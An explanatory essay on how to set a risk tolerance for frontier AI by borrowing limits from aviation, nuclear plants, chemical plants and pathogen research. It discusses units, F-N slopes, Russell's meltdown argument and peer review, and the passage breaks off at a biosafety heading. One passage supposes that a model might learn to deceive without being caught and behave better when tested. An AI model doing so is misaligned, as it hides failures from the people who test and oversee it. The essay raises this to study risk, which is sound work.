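# Choosing which hazards to compare AI with when setting its risk tolerance

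## What it means to borrow a risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the most risk that a regulator, a company or a society will accept from an activity. Regulators have set tolerances, in numbers or in words, for nuclear reactors, airliners, chemical plants and medicines. Governments, companies and researchers have not agreed on one for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. People who want to set a limit on AI risk therefore tend to borrow a tolerance from another hazard. Some cite the aircraft standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, while others cite medicines, which regulators approve despite known side effects. The group of hazards they borrow from is called the comparison class, and the choice of class can change the resulting tolerance by several orders of magnitude.

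International standards define risk in two ways, which Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. ISO 31000, a general guide for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, an effect that can be good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give priority to the safety definition for frontier AI because the main aim there is to protect human life. Under that definition, benefits are not part of the risk and count only when someone decides how much risk to accept. A risk tolerance borrowed from another industry therefore already reflects that industry's benefits.

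Regulators also distinguish individual risk, the yearly chance that an activity kills one exposed person, from societal risk, the yearly chance that one accident kills many people. A chemical works in a remote valley and another on the edge of a city may pose the same individual risk to their nearest neighbours, but the one near the city poses a far greater societal risk. Many regulators limit both, and some use an F-N criterion, under which the permitted frequency of an accident falls as its death toll rises. Every such limit must also be stated per exposure unit, such as a flight-hour, a reactor-year, a year of one person's life or a single decision.

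### Why AI has no settled tolerance of its own

The companies that build frontier models publish thresholds, but mostly ones that don't state how much risk they would tolerate. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as give instructions that would help someone acquire a biological weapon, and triggers extra safety measures when a model reaches it. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, and might say that a release must not raise the chance of someone acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01%. In 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published capability thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues could find no company with a clear limit on likelihood and severity. That same year, at a summit in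 Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable", but the wording let them define those thresholds by capability. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues still see open problems both in setting risk criteria and in judging what risk to accept, and they see no stable scientific consensus about frontier AI to build on.

The companies' preference for capability thresholds is understandable, because a laboratory can test what a model does, whereas estimating risk also requires knowing how many people would misuse the model, how skilled they are, and how well society is defended. But setting a capability threshold still involves a judgement about tolerable risk, since whoever sets it has decided that a model just short of it is safe enough. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies already make this judgement implicitly each time they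 release a model. They would prefer companies to make it openly, by first stating a risk threshold, then modelling how a capability could lead to harm, and finally finding the capability at which the modelled risk passes the threshold.

Koessler and colleagues do not want a numerical risk limit to decide anything alone, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable at present and a company that faces a hard limit has a reason to produce low ones. Another objection is that a general-purpose model, like electricity, has countless effects that its maker can neither foresee nor fairly be held responsible for. Koessler and colleagues accept this in part. They reply that regulators must specify which effects count, and that the case for limiting the developer is strongest where a single event causes large-scale harm and no other company between the developer and the harm can be blamed. This only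 partly answers the objection, since someone still has to decide which effects to include.

AI also differs from older industries in who sets the tolerance. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They found that in all four, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to show that they meet it, while in AI, private firms mainly govern themselves.

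Regulators in other fields also borrow risk tolerances. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators set acceptable levels of risk in three ways: observing what risks people already run, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied, which may be why so many use the same figure for individual risk, one in a million a year. They have not reached the same agreement on societal risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Ehrhart and others in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Anyone borrowing a tolerance for such an accident therefore has to choose between figures that differ by up to a factor of 100,000. Some of the gap may come from differences between the activities rather than between the countries, since the most lenient figure is a British limit for transporting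 dangerous substances and the strictest is a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels.

Regulators sometimes borrow a tolerance for practical reasons. Maritime regulators borrowed aviation's ratio of social benefit to deaths because aviation had good statistics and an excellent safety record, and they measured the benefit by company revenues. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this measure would work for AI, because a basic scientific advance might never show up in anyone's revenue. They also suggest that AI's benefits may not be comparable to any other industry's, in which case regulators may have to do a proper cost-benefit analysis. This is a serious argument against borrowing at all, but the analysis needs figures for harms, benefits and the cost of safety measures, all of which are very uncertain for AI. A borrowed tolerance at least gives regulators a fixed standard to compare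 their estimates with.

### What the other regimes set

The regimes that people cite most often limit quite different things.

| Activity | What the regulator limits | Figure or test | Exposure unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airliners | Each system failure condition that would kill several people | On the order of one in a billion, or less | Flight-hour |
| UK nuclear sites, individual risk | One person's chance of death from accidents | Unacceptable above one in 10,000; no regulatory focus below one in a million | Year, for one person |
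| UK nuclear sites, societal risk | Accidents that kill 100 or more people | Unacceptable above one in 100,000; no regulatory focus below one in 10 million | Year, for one site |
| US nuclear plants | Risk of death to people who live nearby | 0.1% of the same risk from other causes | None of its own: a share of background risk |
| Chemical plants | Individual risk and, in many countries, societal risk | In Britain, at most one in 10,000 for the public and one in 1,000 for workers | Year |
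| Pathogen research | How and where the work happens | Containment level and review, usually no number | Laboratory or project |
| Medicines | Harm to patients against benefit to them | Benefit must outweigh risk | Product |

The British nuclear figures come from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses the country's nuclear sites. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) is a consultation draft. According to ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the consultation closed on 18 September and the final version should follow in December. The figures have no legal force, but inspectors use them to decide where to spend their time. A site above the upper level will get a great deal of attention, while inspectors will leave a credible safety case alone if the risk is below the lower level. The operator's legal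 duty is to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, even when a site is well within the figures. The limits in the chemical-plant row are general limits from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and ONR based its own framework on them.

American nuclear safety goals limit the risk from a plant to a fraction of the other risks people face. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff paper from 2000 gives two such goals. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents that Americans generally face. For the population of the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. If ordinary accidents killed one person in 2,000 each year, the first goal would be one in 2 million. The goals become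 stricter as the other risks fall. They also come from a policy statement, not a regulation, although they have shaped the NRC's decisions on when to require improvements at existing plants.

No single figure of this kind applies to all medicines. Behrens and Özcan report that the American, Danish and Japanese agencies judge each product by whether its benefit to patients outweighs its harm. The US Food and Drug Administration uses upper limits for the rate of adverse events, but a rate that is tolerable for a cancer drug would be far too high for a headache pill. The Danish agency can also change its assessment after approval as it receives reports of side effects.

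Something similar holds for aviation, which has the best-known number. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) guides manufacturers on how to show that equipment is safe enough. A calculated probability of one in a billion is not sufficient under this guidance. No single failure, however improbable, may bring down the aircraft except in very narrow circumstances, and experience that a failure does occur outweighs a calculation that it should not. Someone who applies the one-in-a-billion figure to AI without the single-failure rule has borrowed the part that the FAA regards as a supplement to engineering judgement.

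### The unit problem

Whether one in a billion is a thousand times stricter than one in a million depends on the units. One in a billion per flight-hour is one event in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft, since a year has about 8,766 hours. That figure applies to a single failure condition, and an airliner has many.

The figure's history explains the multiplication. In the 1960s, when the British aviation authority was preparing to certify Concorde, it estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight-hours and that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. It therefore set a ceiling of one per 10 million flight-hours for all system failures combined. Checking every hazard against a shared ceiling was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share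 of one per billion flight-hours. The FAA has kept the value ever since.

Combining the hundred shares reduces the 114,000 years to about 1,140. If 10,000 such aircraft were in the air around the clock and failed at the full allowed rate, one of them would suffer a catastrophic system failure about every six weeks. If each such accident killed everyone on board, a passenger who flew fifty hours a year would run a yearly risk of five in a million, which is above the level at which British nuclear inspectors stop scrutinising a risk. The FAA says its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations", but the arithmetic shows how little a probability conveys on its own. Even within aviation, as the International Federation of Airworthiness observes, people state accident rates per flight, per departure or per flight-hour.

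Koessler and colleagues mistakenly give the British nuclear limits of one in 10,000 and one in a million as rates "per plant-year", whereas the Office for Nuclear Regulation states them as the yearly risk to a person. If the limits applied to each plant separately, someone living beside four reactors could face four times the limit.

The number of scenarios a limit covers matters in the same way. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of one in 10,000 for all three together. The new limit is more than three times as high but permits about the same total risk.

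A query is the most literal AI equivalent of a flight-hour, and probably the worst candidate. A company that answered a billion queries a day could average one catastrophe a day and still meet a limit of one per billion queries. Danger can also build up over many queries, since a person planning an attack would ask many questions over a long time.

Setting a limit for each training run or release fits how companies take risks because, as Koessler and colleagues argue, much of the danger may come from a few decisions to go ahead. But such a limit does not cap the number of decisions, so if the industry made twenty a year, the public would bear roughly twenty times the stated risk. Setting a limit for each model would resemble approving medicines one product at a time, but a model can stay in use for years, and copies cannot be recalled once its parameters are public.

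Koessler and colleagues suggest that measuring risk over twelve months might suit the business cycle, but they note that a plot to build a biological weapon might take several years and fall outside the window. A yearly limit also needs to specify whether it applies to each company or to all companies together. If it applies to each company, the total risk allowed grows with every new entrant. A limit on all companies together comes closest to the risk a member of the public bears, but no single company can ensure that it is met.

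For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, it is also hard to decide what baseline to subtract. Koessler and colleagues would count only the absolute increase in risk that AI causes, but the size of that increase depends on the baseline. If each developer assumes that its rivals will release something just as dangerous, each can present its own contribution as close to zero, and all of them can use this reasoning to justify behaving recklessly.

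### Which frequency, and which standard

Philosophers know a related difficulty as the reference-class problem. John Venn, the nineteenth-century logician, observed that any single thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. An insurer can group a driver with people of his age, residents of his town or owners of red cars. Each group may have a different accident rate, and it is unclear which rate applies to him. In "The reference class problem is your problem too" (2007), Alan Hájek argued that the problem affects the other main accounts of probability as well as those that define it as frequency.

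This problem applies fully to AI, because nobody knows which past events would give the right frequency for an AI catastrophe. Choosing a tolerance is a separate problem of deciding which group of hazards gives the right standard, and even a perfect record of frequencies would not settle it. Suppose a mountain kills one climber in 10,000 a year and a leaking chemical store kills one neighbour in 10,000 a year. Hardly anyone would hold the two to the same limit, because only the climbers chose their risk. British regulators already reason this way when they allow a worker ten times the risk they allow a member of the public. A case for borrowing a tolerance therefore needs both a similarity between the hazards and a moral reason why that similarity should affect what people must put up with.

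Learning how an industry regulates risk is easy to confuse with adopting the level of risk it accepts. Behrens and Özcan concede that no other sector resembles advanced AI in all its key features. Two characteristics guided their choice of four industries: the potential for large-scale, irreversible harm to the public that is hard to predict, and effects that cross borders. An ordinary medicine or food additive doesn't seem to fit the first. All four industries plainly have mature systems of regulation, which makes them good places to learn how to run one but is a weaker reason to adopt their levels of risk.

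A few features account for most of the disagreement over which hazards AI should be compared with, and existing regimes already give weight to each. One is the scale of the worst case. ONR sets a separate, stricter level for accidents with 100 deaths or more, though no part of its framework was designed for a hazard that might kill everyone. Another is irreversibility. An operator who wants to run a nuclear site at heightened risk for a short time should show, among other things, that it could reverse the situation or otherwise recover control. A third is consent, which the climber gives and the neighbour of the chemical store does not. A fourth is whether the people who bear the risk also benefit. A patient gets both the cure and the side effects, while a person who never uses an AI product may still share in its dangers.

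The last feature is how well anyone can estimate the risk. Where knowledge of a risk is uncertain, ONR lets its inspectors focus on the hazard rather than its probability. The FAA goes further for evacuation equipment such as emergency lighting. It exempts this equipment from its probability rule and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead, because too many circumstances can lead to an evacuation for anyone to estimate its probability.

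## The comparison with nuclear plants, chemical plants and aircraft

Governments license hazardous installations, such as nuclear reactors and chemical plants, because their failure could kill many people. Airliners come under similar rules. People who compare frontier AI with these hazards often begin with the odds of catastrophe that AI developers quote. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares quoting such odds to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make it safe.

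Frontier AI resembles these industries in several ways that support the comparison. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a regulator would know whom to hold to a limit. The dangerous steps are easy to identify, because someone has to decide to start a large training run or release a model, much as someone has to decide to start up a reactor. The accidents that people fear most would be rare and kill many at once, so a few years without one would be weak evidence of safety. Most of the dead would also be bystanders. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, stresses the risk to bystanders. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes him accusing governments of "a total dereliction of duty" for letting private companies gamble with everyone's lives.

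Operators of hazardous installations generally have to show that a plant is safe before they start it, and supporters of the comparison want the same rule for AI. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, describes how this works in oil and gas. Its author is a former ExxonMobil engineer, and the essay gives only his or her own views. Engineers place each risk on a grid called a risk matrix according to its yearly probability, rounded to a factor of ten, and the severity of the outcome. The highest single risk that a well-run American company routinely accepts is, very roughly, a one in 10,000 chance per year of one death, which is about the average American's risk of dying in a car crash. When an accident could kill hundreds or thousands, assessors extend the matrix and add several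 layers of protection, and a company does not begin an operation that it cannot show to be safe.

The engineer then tries to place AI on the matrix. The worst credible outcome is human extinction, and for its probability the engineer uses 5–10%, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts. In the engineer's old job, that result would have meant an immediate halt. The essay also notes that mature industries routinely give decision-makers an estimate of residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures, but that no major AI laboratory has published one.

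The engineer admits that the comparison is rough. The survey figure covers the whole field rather than one project in one year, and the matrix leaves out the benefits of AI. The comparison also depends on whether AI extinction counts as a "credible" hazard. Engineers at a chemical plant plan for an exploding reactor vessel but not for a meteor strike. Anyone who thinks AI extinction is like the meteor strike would leave it off the matrix, and nothing in reliability engineering could prove them wrong.

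In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want regulators to set the risk tolerance for AI through a democratic process, as the FAA does for aircraft. Until that happens, they want developers to state their own tolerance and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis. The burden of proof is therefore on developers who think AI's benefits warrant a higher risk.

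Campos and colleagues take their main number, one in a billion flight-hours, from aviation, but they misread it. It is the acceptable frequency of a single failure condition, and they describe it as the acceptable frequency of all catastrophic accidents. Their illustrative tolerance for AI, at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, is far higher than one in a billion. But a developer can't tell whether it has departed from aviation's norm until someone decides which AI harm corresponds to a crash.

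### Russell's argument from meltdowns

Russell has put explicit numbers on the nuclear comparison. Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, quotes him reasoning as follows:

1. An acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year.
2. Extinction is far worse than a meltdown, so its acceptable chance must be lower, at one in 100 million to one in a billion.
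3. Today's AI systems are therefore "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

The argument is appealing partly because it assumes little. Someone only has to agree that society is right to limit the risk of meltdowns and that a worse accident should have a stricter limit. They don't need a theory about the value of future generations or a forecast of how AI would kill anyone.

The third step depends on an estimate of the present risk, which Russell takes from the industry. Whitworth reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, Elon Musk at 20% and Sundar Pichai of Google at 10%. But 10% is ten million times one in 100 million, not 100,000 times. The multiple is 100,000 if the 10% is spread evenly over a century, which makes it one in 1,000 a year, but Whitworth's article doesn't include that step.

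According to Koch in *Germansplaining*, Russell used different figures in a talk in Munich. He said that we accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a meltdown and might accept a one-in-100-million risk of extinction, but that some chief executives admit to a risk closer to one in ten. He concluded that we are off by a factor of ten million. His calculation divides the chance that a catastrophe ever happens by a yearly limit, so it overstates the gap unless all the danger falls within one year.

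The meltdown figure changed by a factor of ten between the two versions while one in 100 million stayed the same, which suggests that Russell's limit on extinction risk doesn't depend on the meltdown figure. The limit may have a separate source, since Koch's account compares one in 100 million to the risk from an asteroid. Setting the limit close to the natural risk of extinction has some appeal, but that is a different argument from the one about reactors.

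### What nuclear regulators set for a meltdown

The closest regulatory term to a meltdown is core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel. Regulators count it per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises an international survey of limits on core damage, to which more than twenty regulators and technical organisations contributed.

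Most of the limits are far looser than one in ten million. The United States and Japan have an objective of one in 10,000 per reactor-year. China, South Korea and Hungary use one in 10,000 for existing plants and one in 100,000 for new ones. India and the Netherlands are the strictest, with a limit of one in a million. Gordon and colleagues call one in 100,000 the common benchmark. The regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no number. Russell's Munich figure therefore matches the strictest national limits, and the figure he gave Whitworth is ten times stricter than any.

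One in ten million does appear in nuclear regulation, but for worse events than core damage. One such event is a large release, in which a lot of radioactive material also escapes from the plant. The typical limit for that is one in a million, but India sets one in ten million for large early releases caused by faults inside the plant at full power. Swedish plant operators aim for the same figure for large releases. In Britain, inspectors stop pressing for improvements against an accident that kills 100 people once its likelihood is below one in ten million. The distinction between core damage and these events matters because a meltdown doesn't always kill people. The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, and nobody died at the time.

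The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the American history of the one-in-a-million figure. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert body that advises the NRC, proposed it for a serious accident, meaning one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner. The NRC later considered the same figure for large releases, but NRC (1998) records that its staff concluded they could not develop the guideline as proposed. In NRC (1997) the staff instead used one in 10,000 for core damage and one in 100,000 for a large early release.

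The American figure of one in 10,000 also partly reflects what engineers could demonstrate. In 1980 the advisory committee doubted that anyone could show, with very high confidence, that meltdowns were much rarer than that, because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures were too hard to analyse. It therefore proposed a second limit on the chance of a large release once the fuel had melted. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade body, chose one in 10,000 because it wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than once every few decades across all the reactors it expected to be running. The world now has about 400 power reactors, so a chance of one in 10,000 a year for each would mean a damaged core every 25 years on average, whereas Russell's one in ten million would mean one every 25,000 years.

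Russell's conclusion still holds after the correction for anyone who accepts the executives' estimates, though the risk exceeds the limit by a much smaller multiple. If we start from the American limit of one in 10,000 and keep his view that extinction deserves a limit 10 to 100 times stricter, the limit becomes one in 100,000 to one in a million. A risk of one in 1,000 a year would still be 100 to 1,000 times too high. Someone who thinks the true risk is one in a billion a year could accept that limit and still see no reason to stop.

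Russell also wants a stricter procedure than the NRC's. In Koch's account, developers would have to show that the risk of losing control is below a set threshold before they could deploy a product. The NRC treats its safety goals as general guidance and doesn't use them to decide on specific licences.

### How much stricter a limit should be when more people could die

Russell makes the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, but he gives no rule for choosing that factor. Regulators' F-N criteria provide one. They limit F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. On a graph where each step along either axis is a factor of ten, the limit is usually a straight line, and its downward slope shows how quickly the limit tightens as N increases.

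With a slope of -1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Frequency multiplied by deaths stays constant, so the rule is neutral about size, and one accident with 1,000 deaths counts the same as 100 accidents with ten deaths each. With a slope of -2, that accident must be a hundred times rarer. This rule is averse to large accidents because it allows fewer expected deaths from them than from small ones.

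There are reasonable arguments for both slopes. Someone who counts every life equally will prefer -1, because a steeper slope can lead a regulator to prevent one large accident but accept more deaths in small ones. The argument for a steeper slope is that a disaster can destroy a whole community and overwhelm hospitals and rescue services that would cope with the same number of deaths spread over years. In 1980 the American advisory committee compromised by applying a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 to early deaths, to give operators a reason to reduce the worst accidents. If the coefficient works as an exponent, as such coefficients usually do, 1,000 deaths in one accident count as about 4,000. The NRC's numerical objectives of 1983 did not include the coefficient.

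The Netherlands uses the steeper slope. Gordon and colleagues list its limit for nuclear plants as 0.001/N² a year for accidents that kill more than ten people. The limit is 0.001/100, or one in 100,000 a year, at ten deaths and one in ten million at 100 deaths, the same as the lower British level for an accident of that size. At 1,000 deaths it is one in a billion.

The formula has no upper limit, so we can enter the world's population of about 8 billion. The table shows the result, along with the results for two gentler slopes that start from the same point.

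| Slope | Limit at 10 deaths | Limit at 1,000 deaths | Limit at 8 billion deaths | Expected deaths per year at the last limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 (neutral to size) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 10^14 | 0.0001 |
| -1.2 (the 1980 American coefficient) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 25 million | About 2 in 10^16 | 0.000002 |
| -2 (the Dutch criterion) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion | About 1.6 in 10^23 | About 1 in 10^13 |

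No safety assessment could show that a risk is as low as 1.6 in 10^23 a year, because the chance that the assessors had made a mistake would be far larger than the risk itself. An event that rare would happen about once in 5 trillion times the age of the universe. The limit from the neutral slope is hardly more useful. If asteroids threaten humanity with extinction at a rate of one in 100 million a year, that natural risk is already nearly a million times the limit.

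We can learn very little about extinction from these figures. At 1,000 deaths, where regulators actually use such rules, the limits from slopes of -1 and -2 differ by a factor of 100. At 8 billion deaths they differ by a factor of 800 million, entirely because of a choice of slope that nobody made with extinction in mind. The Dutch rule also counts only the deaths that follow a high dose of radiation, which specialists call deterministic effects, and leaves out later cancers. A reactor accident could kill people in this way only fairly close to the plant, so the rule could never have applied to the whole world, even in the nuclear industry.

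Russell's limit is lenient by the standard of F-N criteria. If a meltdown killed 100 people, extinction would kill 80 million times as many, yet he tightens the limit by a factor of only 10 to 100. His range allows between 8 and 80 expected deaths a year worldwide. The limit looks stricter as a limit on individual risk. Because extinction would kill everyone, each person's risk equals the chance of extinction, so Russell's range is 100 to 1,000 times stricter than the lower British level of one in a million a year. A regulator who considered only individual risk could allow a one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction, or 8,000 expected deaths a year.

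The American nuclear safety goals cap a plant's contribution at 0.1% of the existing risk. If the existing risk of extinction is the one in 100 million posed by an asteroid, the same cap would limit AI's contribution to one in 100 billion. Nuclear regulation therefore supports a very low limit on extinction risk but doesn't determine a specific one, because extending different rules can yield almost any figure between one in a million and 1.6 in 10^23.

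They are more useful for smaller AI disasters, such as a cyberattack that kills a few hundred people, because regulators designed them for a range that includes deaths on that scale. Russell has also asked for something similar, telling NDTV at a summit in India in 2026 that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". Regulators would still have to decide what the limit applies to, since the Dutch rule covers one plant and the people near it, while a single AI model can affect people in every country.

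### Differences between a reactor and a model

Engineers understand the physics of a reactor, and a reactor stays on one site and has one main purpose. AI models differ on all three counts, and people can also use them as weapons.

The engineer writing for MIRI accepts the first difference, that safety engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed models of how a plant can fail, while AI laboratories have benchmarks. Supporters of the comparison reply that an operator who can't show that a plant is safe has no right to start it, and the history of nuclear power partly supports them. American regulators began licensing reactors long before anyone could calculate the probability of an accident. They assumed that severe accidents would happen, estimated an upper bound on the harm, and relied on containment buildings and distance from cities to protect the public. A government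 can therefore regulate a hazardous installation without a numerical tolerance, provided it can bound the worst-case harm and contain the accident.

It is hard to do either with AI, because a model is easy to copy. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run it, so no single operator can be held to a limit. The risk from AI also doesn't fall with distance, as it does around a plant. The American advisory committee expected relatively few people to bear as much risk as those living at the edge of the site, so a limit that protected the closest neighbours would protect everyone else by a wider margin.

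The comparison works better for the period before release, when a model still runs only on its developer's computers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger begins at this stage, because companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods without regulators knowing. Of the four industries it examines, it calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI, and it compares a reactor meltdown with a takeover by a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. As a warning, it cites research finding that before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japanese operators and officials followed formal procedures while overlooking inconvenient facts.

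Critics of nuclear comparisons have pointed out that nuclear weapons involve centralised control, clear physical constraints and discrete catastrophic events, none of which applies to AI. Kierans and colleagues reply that their comparison is with civilian power plants. That answers the part of the objection about arms races, but reactors also have a central operator, physical constraints and discrete accidents, so the other differences remain. Kierans and colleagues also admit that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear. This weakens their argument less than it would weaken Russell's, because they borrow documentation and liability rules from the nuclear industry rather than a numerical limit.

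Deliberate misuse is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply a nuclear risk figure to AI. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of its 1983 safety goals because it had no basis for measuring those risks, although it meant to keep them very low by other means. France's limit of one in 100,000 for core damage in new plants also excludes malicious acts. These figures are tolerances for accidents, but much of the concern about AI is about people who would use a model to attack others, and nuclear regulators never worked out a figure for the equivalent risk. Kierans and colleagues do find a usable rule for misuse in nuclear liability. A nuclear operator remains liable for harm caused by a third party if its own security was inadequate, and they would hold AI companies to the same standard.

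Even an AI accident with no human attacker may not resemble a mechanical failure. The MIRI essay distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare in the boot. Hidden failures are more dangerous because people discover them only in an emergency. If a developer trains a model to pass tests for deception, the model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to deceive without being caught, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. A good test record is weaker evidence for a model than for a valve, because a model might behave better when it is being tested.

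A reactor's narrow purpose also affects the tolerance, because regulators could compare it with other ways to generate electricity. The American advisory committee noted in 1980 that pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than ten delayed cancer deaths for the same output, with a goal of fewer than two. In 1983 the NRC likewise set a goal that the risk to society from nuclear plants should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity. An AI risk tolerance borrowed from nuclear power would therefore depend partly on a judgement about the risks of coal.

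Frontier AI has no obvious alternative to compare it with, as a nuclear plant has the coal plant, and people who see AI as a general-purpose technology would reject the idea of a single product with a single alternative. Russell takes this difference as a reason for more caution. According to Koch's account of his talk, we tolerate the risk of a meltdown because the benefit is clear and the safeguards are quantifiable. If neither is true of AI, we should presumably tolerate less risk. This argument is right about the safeguards, but an unclear benefit could still turn out to be much larger than one power station's electricity, in which case the nuclear figure might be too strict.

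Aircraft raise a further difficulty because passengers choose to fly, benefit from it, and board a type of aircraft that has already flown many times. Russell himself uses aviation to show how AI differs. He told Whitworth that building machines more capable than people is like putting the whole world on a plane that takes off, never lands, and has to work perfectly for ever without a test flight. If he is right, AI has no record like the earlier flights that make it reasonable to board an airliner, and a risk tolerance set for airliners is too lenient for AI.

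### Borrowing an institution from nuclear power

David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, argued in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that the AI industry should copy the nuclear industry's system of peer review. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies realised that one badly run plant could destroy public trust in all of them, so they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Experts from each company inspect the other companies' plants. Victor credits the system with making reactors safer and more profitable over almost five decades. A global version modelled on it helps to review nearly every reactor in the world. Victor sits on INPO's advisory board, so he is not a neutral judge of its record.

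Victor separates two functions of regulation. The first is to learn about new risks and help companies avoid the worst of them, as INPO does. The second is to impose binding rules and penalties. He believes AI executives who call for regulation mostly have the first in mind. The first kind of regulation needs inspectors who understand the technology, and nearly everyone who does works in the industry. It doesn't need an agreed figure for tolerable risk, so it avoids the problems with base rates and slopes.

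It has problems of its own, several of which Victor acknowledges. Nuclear companies lend their staff to INPO, but AI companies would be reluctant to part with key engineers or risk exposing their secrets to rivals. Victor would instead hire some of the many engineers who worry about AI safety, at salaries high enough to keep them. Open models may need different treatment from closed ones. Industries also tend to regulate themselves because they fear that the government will otherwise do it more harshly, and Victor thinks the American government can no longer make that threat credible. But he notes that a few companies control most of the frontier market, so a small group could start the system in the United States and expand it later. He sees Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside AI companies as a step in this direction but thinks it lacks the necessary independence.

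Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, makes a similar proposal in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. He would have AI companies evaluate one another's models before release, share safety information securely and agree on capabilities that none of them will build, with independent auditors to check. He warns that such a body could turn into a cartel or a public-relations exercise, and he thinks it can work only under public authority. He concedes that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms and that a nuclear plant is harder to hide than a model's parameters. Unlike Russell, Bhardwaj considers a catastrophic AI mistake less of an existential threat than a nuclear one. People who disagree about the worst case can therefore agree on peer review more easily than on a numerical limit.

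The nuclear industry created INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident scared companies into acting. Public support for nuclear power in the United States fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Bhardwaj. Victor doubts that any AI incident so far has been serious enough to have the same effect. Russell told Whitworth that the head of one AI company expects no effective regulation without a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Three Mile Island was a mild accident, and AI's first large accident may not be as mild.

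Peer review also doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable. INPO's inspectors visit plants that the NRC has already licensed, so they can focus on how well a company runs its reactor without deciding whether the public should bear the risk of having one. Inspectors of frontier AI models would have no equivalent licence to rely on. If they found a serious danger, they would have to judge whether it was too great or leave that judgement to the company that built the model.

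## The comparison with pathogen research

Agencies that fund research on dangerous pathogens have to judge beforehand whether an experiment is too risky. In several ways, AI is more like this field than like nuclear power. Pathogen researchers work in laboratories to gain knowledge, and the danger arises before anyone has a product to sell. An escaped pathogen can spread by itself, so living far from the laboratory offers little protection. Biologists also have to plan for people misusing their results, a risk that the nuclear safety figures leave out.

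Two experiments on bird flu, which became public in 2011, had all of these features. The H5N1 virus killed more than 60% of the people it was known to infect but rarely passed from one person to another. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, two laboratories wanted to find the genetic changes that would let it spread among mammals, so that health agencies could watch for them in wild viruses. They made strains that spread more easily, which is a form of gain-of-function research. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the teams, described his strain as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that an American advisory board then asked for key details to be cut from both papers so that nobody could repeat the work to cause harm. The board thought that publishing the method was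 dangerous even though the virus had not escaped.

### Biosafety levels

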